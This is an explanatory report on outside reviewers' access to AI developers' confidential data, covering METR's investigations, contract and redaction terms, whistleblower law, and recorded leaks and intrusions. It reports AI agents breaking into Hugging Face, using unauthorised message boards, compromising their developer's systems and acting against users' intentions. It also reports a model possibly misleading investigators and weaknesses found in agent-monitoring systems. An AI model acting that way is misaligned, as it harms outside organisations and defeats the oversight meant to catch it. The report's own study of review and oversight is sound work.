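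In May 2025, Anthropic also required partners that run its models to have security equivalent to its own, including audit logs and protections against insiders. Such requirements aren't always met. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work.

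### METR's rules for its own staff

Reviewers also need access rules, because they hold secrets from several developers. METR's policy, which it described in February 2026, focuses much more than the developers' documents on how people accidentally reveal information in conversation.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public material to material that only a particular team may see. Staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that nobody has to remember it. The strictest rules cover an unreleased model's abilities, the testing schedule and the developer's name, which only the researchers directly involved know. More staff can see METR's own methods and test tasks.

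For each unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff then refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. This keeps them in the habit and protects the developer's identity if someone overhears. However, only a few companies build such models, so someone who also heard the planned release date could probably guess the developer.

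METR's software could also reveal information. The AI agents it uses in tests are public, and its core team can normally see the code that analyses the results. For each evaluation, METR makes secret copies of the agents and the code that only the people assigned to the work can open. Only they can send prompts to the model and see its answers, and METR's evaluation platform blocks everyone else from the transcripts. These restrictions also limit the damage if an intruder takes over one researcher's account.

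METR trains new staff individually, with a colleague playing someone who asks awkward questions. It also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as the title of a calendar event on a screen outside a meeting room, or a bet on a prediction market about something they know from work.

Another warning is that truthful denials can reveal when METR has access to a model. If staff denied having access whenever they had none and declined to comment whenever they had it, anyone who heard "no comment" would know that METR had access. Staff therefore have to avoid confirming that they lack access, even when the truth seems harmless.

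METR's staff should also be careful when giving opinions. They may compare two models' published results, but they should not say that no developer is close to a particular ability, because a listener could take this as a hint about unreleased models. This restriction can prevent METR's researchers from correcting a false public impression, even when they are among the few outsiders who could.

METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews what went wrong and praises people who handle secrets carefully. This should encourage staff to report their own mistakes, but METR's account does not include the number of slips or their consequences. It also doesn't include the number of people assigned to an evaluation, but METR lists 27 technical staff on its website, so the group would be fairly small even if all of them had access.

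Outside auditors have checked security controls at some of these organisations. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers whether controls are suitably designed. OpenAI and Anthropic have the Type II version, for which an auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of time. This is better evidence than a policy alone, but the audits cover security in general and don't establish whether the right number of people had access to a particular review.

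### What reviewers agree to

OpenAI controls both what its testers may see and what they may publish. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. Before publication, OpenAI reviews their work for confidential information and factual errors.

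The contract treats the answers of unreleased models, and anything a tester produced with those models, as confidential. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it when the tester wants to publish. Results from a new model therefore become easier to publish after its release. A version without refusal training may never be released, so results from it could stay confidential much longer. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

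Checking reports for factual accuracy gives OpenAI more influence than checking them for secrets would. A company can protect a trade secret by asking the tester to delete a sentence, but if it disputes a report's accuracy, it can also challenge the conclusions. OpenAI points out that METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after this process. These reports show that OpenAI approves some work, but not what it asked testers to change or whether it ever refused permission.

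OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or in free use of its models, and states that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. Refusing funding removes one source of pressure on a reviewer, but the reviewer still needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

Some of OpenAI's terms protect the tester. Where necessary, OpenAI has agreed to "zero-data retention", meaning it does not store the testers' prompts or the model's answers. This would reduce the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe, if OpenAI keeps its promise.

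Anthropic promises more freedom to reviewers of its risk reports. They may publish anything except confidential details, such as a model's size or design, and may criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review. Anthropic asks them to judge whether its redactions are reasonable. It will withhold material from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not simply to reduce the risk of a leak. It may also divide the report among several reviewers.

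These promises don't prove that Anthropic treats its model testers more generously than OpenAI does, because they cover the review of a written report, whereas OpenAI's contracts cover tests of a model. Anthropic calls the review process an experiment. Reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

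Developers have also begun to set security rules for testers. In August 2026, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run the tests in isolated systems, without internet access by default. It also asked them to check the setup before each evaluation and monitor the model throughout. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised recommendations for testers in the same month. The main aim is to contain the models, but the rules can also increase the number of people with access, because somebody has to read the transcript when a monitor raises an alarm.

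### When secrecy hides a safety problem

Strict need-to-know rules reduce the number of employees who can report a danger. A manager could exploit this by restricting access to an embarrassing test result while claiming to protect trade secrets. Employees who do see the result may still believe that a confidentiality agreement forbids them to mention it.

The usual reply is that a developer can restrict information and still protect the people who report problems. Anthropic's policy allows staff to report possible breaches of it anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter.

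Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments help only people who already know about a problem, so the rule about 200 readers matters for employees outside the restricted group.

An internal auditor could help without greatly increasing the number of people with access. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a chief auditor who works inside the company but reports to its board. Only the auditor's team, or even the chief auditor alone, would see the most sensitive records, and outside specialists would rely on answers that the team had verified. The outsiders would have to trust an employee of the company they were reviewing. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that people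 may see a purely internal audit as the company checking its own work, and favour combining internal and external auditors.

Some of this protection is now law in California. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in the introduction to its own framework. The law also forbids developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting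 channel.

SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer who came across a problem while collecting files for an auditor. It also appears to exclude contractors and outside reviewers, because they are not the developer's employees, though other whistleblower laws may protect them. Private reviewers are not on the list of people to whom an employee may report, so the law would not protect an employee who told METR about a problem that the company wanted to keep secret.

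What reviewers may disclose depends largely on their contracts. The excerpts that OpenAI published allow a tester to disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts include no exception for a tester who decides to warn a regulator. Anthropic's reviewers may publish their concerns unless this would reveal confidential information. A reviewer might therefore find a danger that they couldn't explain without disclosing a trade secret. Developers could address this by naming in the contract a government official to whom the reviewer may report in confidence.

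## Reports of reviews carried out at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

A few published reviews, most of them involving METR, record how the limits set by policies and contracts worked once outside reviewers had arrived. METR's report of 26 August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident is the best place to start because it describes at length how the reviewers worked and what they couldn't check.

### Six days at OpenAI

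METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July 2026, and the three visitors began work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August. Over the six days, METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. The investigators would establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, then look for causes in their training. OpenAI agreed to part of this proposal.

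| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not of the main model |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |

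Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones in the proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

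The visitors' two main sources were the transcripts, which included the raw chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from a store that the agents had used to communicate. The team sorted these entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. The visitors could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for anything else. They examined another 18.8 million entries in the same store with an OpenAI researcher to find out whether they contained messages.

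Having staff run the searches for reviewers follows the principle of least privilege, but it makes the reviewers dependent on those staff. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

The material was also far too long for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would finish fewer than four transcripts of that length.

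The team needed more access because it relied on AI agents. OpenAI's filters at first interfered with the work, so the company provided GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters and, for some of the analysis, a version without its usual restrictions. These versions are more dangerous than the models most customers can use. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

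The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the visitors, called it "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

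GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the team could not rule out that it was misleading them on purpose. METR replies that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. That seems right, but the time available was also one of the investigation's limits.

### What the second and third visits changed

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI explained during the second visit that it had found them by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for studying the attack, but they can't show how common the behaviour was because the search favours transcripts that contain it.

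In its first private report, METR questioned how OpenAI had built the datasets, and in its second it described gaps in them. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI had selected them with a much simpler search, for any agent that had used the main message store during the week of the incident.

The team then tested how complete the collection was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity in the store. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of that activity.

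A sample of 100 is small, but it is enough for this purpose. If the true share is 95%, the margin of error is about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{100}}\approx 0.04$$

or four percentage points. The real figure might be a little lower than METR's estimate, but the collection was very unlikely to be missing half the activity. After the first two visits, the team had no comparable assurance.

The extra days also let the team correct a misunderstanding. The team had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. On the second visit the team worked out a way to estimate the times, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact ones so that the team could check the method.

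METR writes that both return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led to major revisions. Of the published cases, this is about the closest to an experiment on access, because the same three people examined the same incident first with a narrow selection of evidence and then with nearly all of it. Their conclusions improved, which supports the argument for giving a few people deep access. The arrangement was fragile, however, since the original plan would have ended the work on 31 July with the 285 transcripts.

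### What OpenAI cut, and what METR accepted

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from the agents' own words. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

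A paraphrase can preserve the main point of a passage, but readers can't judge whether METR understood the original. This is especially important here because METR found some passages hard to interpret and marked the uncertain parts. In addition to its redactions, OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

Critics objected to the terms as well as the cuts. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the conditions, limited the investigation to the single week of the attack and admitted the researchers for only a few days. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the criticism about the one-week limit is close to accurate for what METR examined.

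OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the system holding the messages that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR's transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July.

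OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's 91 pages on the attack. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so the public has to rely on the company's account for most of the period. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told reporters that he couldn't know whether the incident was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

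METR defends the arrangement partly by citing its effect on other companies. Its staff knew that a harsh investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that this concern influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but stand by their substantive claims. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly, supplying more data on request and letting outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way.

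METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so the defence is fairly persuasive about the facts in the report, but it is less persuasive about tone and emphasis. A reviewer who needs to be invited back has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible descriptions, and a reader who sees only one description can't tell whether it is the milder one.

### Private reports for four companies

METR had tried a different arrangement earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, and how hard they would then be to stop.

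Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR therefore had confidential information from four competitors at once, so the order of its reports mattered. It first prepared a private report for each company. Once each company had approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

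The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before planned publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR calls this an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR was also able to publish substantial findings. The Decoder notes that the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

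A company that approves the facts can still have considerable influence over the conclusions by removing evidence that would make them convincing. METR admits that companies cut several interesting supporting details and that it didn't note each cut. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

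Any company could also leave without public notice at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information. METR offered this option to help maintain its relationships with the companies, and it may well have made them more willing to join. But it can badly distort what the public learns. For example, if a reviewer finds serious problems at four of ten companies and three of those four leave silently, readers see problems at one company in seven (14%) instead of four in ten (40%). METR told readers about the exit option, so they know that the published group may be incomplete.

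### How a redaction summary statement works

To address redactions that readers cannot see, METR mainly uses a redaction summary statement, a short notice at the top of a report. In the pilot, METR used the notice to state that the companies had redacted no information important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it. The OpenAI report has a similar notice. When METR and OpenAI could agree on wording, METR described the redaction where it occurred. When they could not agree, readers can still learn from the notice whether anything important is missing without explanation.

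The promise is narrower than it may look. Let $C$ be everything that the developer cut, $I$ the cuts that the reviewer considers important to its conclusions, and $N$ the cuts that the report mentions. A clean statement means that

$$I \subseteq N$$

so the report mentions every important cut. It gives no information about the size of $C$, and the reviewer alone decides what belongs in $I$. The details that the four companies removed were in $C$, but METR didn't consider them important enough to require a mention.

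The statement also doesn't show how much evidence remains. A reviewer could write the same sentence whether the report had lost two adjectives or most of its data, as long as the report described the missing data in general terms. Readers need to look at those descriptions as well as the notice.

If METR has secured the right to disclose that a developer cut material, and whether METR's findings depended on it, the developer can't easily hide that it withheld something. This disclosure takes little effort and exposes no additional secrets, provided that the description of the cuts doesn't reveal what was removed.

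### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and METR judges them. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. METR read both the full and redacted drafts, then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance. In the accompanying document, METR (2025) noted that the public version already contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited.

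A reviewer also has to keep track of which version of a text it is endorsing. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and another received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one, and promised a new review if any differences affected its opinions. Besides non-public evidence from Anthropic, METR used its own earlier measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete, which made it a little less dependent on what Anthropic chose to share.

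METR was much more critical in May 2026. Anthropic's February risk report included a section on the danger that AI might take over AI research, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to a staff survey's small sample and overly coarse questions. METR says it had read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

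That section had no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which the public couldn't examine. Counting redactions is a poor way to measure openness, because a company can publish a report without redactions and still withhold the evidence behind it.

The contractual terms are also a poor predictor of what a developer will do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes in wording and method. Two weeks later, METR published a review based on far more access, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from that review.

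### Eleven weeks of data, most of it unpublished

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Anthropic gave METR codenames for the unreleased models, such as "Model 2". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying it understood that Anthropic used different codenames internally. Using different names makes it harder for someone who overhears remarks at both METR and Anthropic to connect them.

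METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and called that figure very uncertain too.

In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Without access to the data, a reviewer who could only interview staff would have had much less evidence to check such estimates against.

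In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration overall. Outsiders with only the public report could hardly have established this.

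The public couldn't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that people therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's had doubts about how to interpret the data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details removed were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That would increase the risks that concerned METR, he argued. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call.

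The argument for withholding the evidence has some merit, since a precise account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to every competitor. But it would justify withholding almost anything useful about the subject, and the company that applies it also benefits from the secrecy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. A second reviewer could reduce this conflict of interest by reading the full evidence and publishing only whether it supported METR's estimate, though this would give a few more people access.

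### Reviewers with desks at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to a separate METR investigation after its models hacked into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company announced the terms on 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR would have broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with its investigators. The first agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. These terms addressed two weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation, its short visits and its narrow range of dates.

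In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for its model Claude to review, and the company found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

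Having to hand over its records thus gives a developer a reason to check them again, which helps even before a reviewer reads them. But a reviewer who had received only the original 141,000 transcripts might never have learned that others existed.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. The report on Anthropic's speed of progress came out the next day, but it is part of a different project. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no findings on the hacking incidents, although that list omits some of its research reports.

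METR has also sent people to work at developers for longer periods. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic with need-to-know access, tested systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on similar tests at OpenAI.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories,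 and METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' design because METR's staff may also work with other companies. Anthropic aims to share it, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. METR has an information barrier too, so even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This keeps the group with access small, but it also limits how many colleagues can check the six people's reasoning.

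The terms were negotiated. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

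Anthropic is developing three tiers of external review. Unlike the AL1 to AL3 scale, these tiers also determine what a reviewer may publish. In the first tier, reviewers investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR's team is in the third tier and has similar publication rights and the same access as an employee.

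SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. It is reasonable to test a new reviewer's discretion before showing it more, but Anthropic judges the result, which gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient in the review that should establish its independence.

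### The cases compared

The table leaves out the investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents and the two three-week tests of monitoring systems.

| Review | Reviewers and time | What they saw | What reviewers or readers did not get | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days at OpenAI's offices | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Reviewers could not run the main model or search the training data | Could cut any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
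| Pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | METR, about a month | Leading internal models, raw chain of thought, internal information | Readers did not get some supporting details | Approved non-public facts and could leave silently, but had no veto over the public report |
| Anthropic's earlier risk reports, October 2025–May 2026 | METR, three reviews | Internal documents and answers to questions | Readers did not get some internal tests and survey data | Did not prevent METR from publishing a critical verdict |
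| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | Three authors | The internal risk report | Reviewers had no evidence beyond that report | Could veto or redact the review and did neither |
| Anthropic's speed of progress, August–October 2026 | METR, about 11 weeks | Data on training and unreleased models, staff interviews | Readers did not get most of the evidence that METR found most useful | Could redact non-public information |
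| METR team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people with desks at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as a risk assessor would | Reviewers could not see customer data, privileged material or model design | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR may dispute |

The reported headcounts are of visitors or authors. METR's figure of nine researchers at OpenAI covers the people its team interviewed in some depth, and excludes anyone who collected data, checked the draft for secrets or approved the terms. These cases therefore don't show how many employees gained access to sensitive information because of a review, though those employees may well outnumber the visitors.

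All these companies also volunteered, and they chose the timing and the reviewer. Developers that expected bad results could decline, so the published cases are a poor guide to how the whole industry would behave under review. Regulators with the power to demand records would also deal with less willing companies. METR carried out every review in the table, so some of what looks typical of external reviews may be typical only of METR.

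There are also too few cases to establish that this kind of access is safe. Suppose ten reviews had taken place with no known leaks. If the chance of a leak were 26% per review, ten reviews in a row would still produce no leaks about 5% of the time, because $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$. Ten reviews without a leak would rule out very high leak rates with some confidence, but not a rate of one in five. Some leaks might also go undetected, because a competitor who learned a training method from a reviewer would have a strong incentive to keep quiet about it.

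## Recorded leaks and intrusions involving staff, contractors and reviewers

METR, which carried out most of the reviews described above, published an account on 31 August 2026 of two attacks on its own systems that spring (METR, 2026). After investigating with its security consultants, METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treats both attacks as near misses. Several AI companies that work with METR saw the account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response to their comments.

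### METR's four categories of data

METR sorts its data and API keys, the codes that let a program use a model, by how much harm a leak would do. METR calls this scheme simplified, and it is coarser than the six confidentiality levels its staff use for documents and conversations.

| Category | Data | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results that anyone can read | None listed |
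| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include a hidden chain of thought | Keys to private models, hidden chains of thought or models without their usual safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training processes, release dates and developers' internal incidents | None listed |

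Information barriers surround categories 3 and 4. In categories 1 and 2, METR tries to slow its researchers down as little as possible.

### A stolen key

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the app running there, much of it written by an AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login check. For several days, anyone who found the server could use it.

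METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. They added their own login key so they could come back. Over three weeks, they used METR's key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

That is about $29,000 a day. METR's legitimate work at OpenAI that summer used about $67,000 a day, so the theft could look like an ordinary evaluation. METR's staff were also used to odd error messages when testing unreleased models, and not all of them could see on their dashboard which requests had hit the developer's limits. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

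The theft did little harm because the researcher had no access to categories 3 and 4. The server therefore held only a key to public models, which gave the attacker the same access any customer can buy. If a colleague with a category 3 key had made the same mistake, the attacker could have used an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, for three weeks. Restricting access by category did not prevent the theft or help METR notice it.

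Once METR realised that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, it revoked all the researcher's access, replaced the keys on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. The security firm Calif also checked independently, and the investigation found no compromise beyond the one key. METR has since clarified its rules about putting its keys and data on outside machines. Researchers now need a security review before they put an app online.

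### A flaw in a public website

In early May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, and sent staff deceptive messages. METR is an attractive target because it holds several developers' secrets.

METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. This was sensible, although it presumably stopped a lot of evaluation work too.

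Around the same time, a serious bug in METR's public website for reading transcripts made it possible to reach unpublished evaluation data. The site let visitors query a database, and the queries were supposed to return only public data. METR had meant the database to hold nothing more sensitive than category 2, but someone had mistakenly put some category 3 outputs there.

Some sensitive outputs were available to anyone who found the bug because they had been misfiled. Otherwise, the bug would have exposed only category 2 data. Without the bug, the misfiling would have exposed the sensitive outputs only within METR. Even a good barrier gives a file the wrong protection if someone puts it in the wrong place. METR researchers without sensitive access could presumably open the misfiled outputs too, and they are among the people the barrier should keep out.

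An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR took that part of the site offline and paid a reward. METR had already switched that part off once, in its first response to the attack, but turned it back on a few days later without noticing the bug.

The attackers had sent requests to this part of the site before METR knew about them, but they didn't come back to it. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. To take the sensitive transcripts, they would also have had to identify them and download them without causing any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely. This reasoning is fairly persuasive, but it depends on METR's own logs. METR has since extended its logging of database queries, so its records from May were probably less complete than its current ones.

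METR has also hired a security lead and made its credentials expire sooner. It has moved its public websites onto separate systems, so a badly configured website should no longer be able to expose internal data, even if someone has misfiled that data.

### Contractors and suppliers

Surge AI, a company whose gig workers help train AI models, left a spreadsheet in a Google Drive folder that anyone could open. It listed the websites workers should use or avoid while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the folder stayed open until Business Insider pointed it out. Anthropic told Business Insider that Surge had made the document without its involvement. Hurel and colleagues date the news report to July 2024, but the article they cite is from 23 July 2025. Price (2025), in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers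 Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, gives the same 2025 date. Hurel and colleagues also use the case as an example of lingering access, although an open folder is better described as a mistake.

Developers themselves also leave sensitive information publicly accessible by mistake. In March 2026, journalists found details of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model in a data store that the company had left open to the public. Fortune (2026) compared this with a 2018 case in which a file on Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch.

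Hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI models, to collect passwords and keys. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code, and published samples. Mercor did not respond to questions about that claim.

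Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The three competing developers had all shared information with Mercor, and restricting access within their own offices could not protect what Mercor held.

Information stolen in the Mercor breach may have helped with another leak a few weeks later. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group of companies because it considered the model dangerous in the hands of attackers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing an unnamed source and documents, reported that members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic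 investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group used that person's credentials and details from the Mercor breach to find the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

If the report is right, this is the recent case closest to a leak by a reviewer. But evaluating a model can mean anything from testing it for dangerous abilities to rating its answers, and the reports don't specify which the contractor did.

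Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what may be the same event, in which data-labelling contractors misused a key they had obtained through a flaw. Mythos was one of the models they used. The Next Web reports that this route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos for about two, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't obtain model weights or customer data. The key only let them use the models, not copy them, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route.

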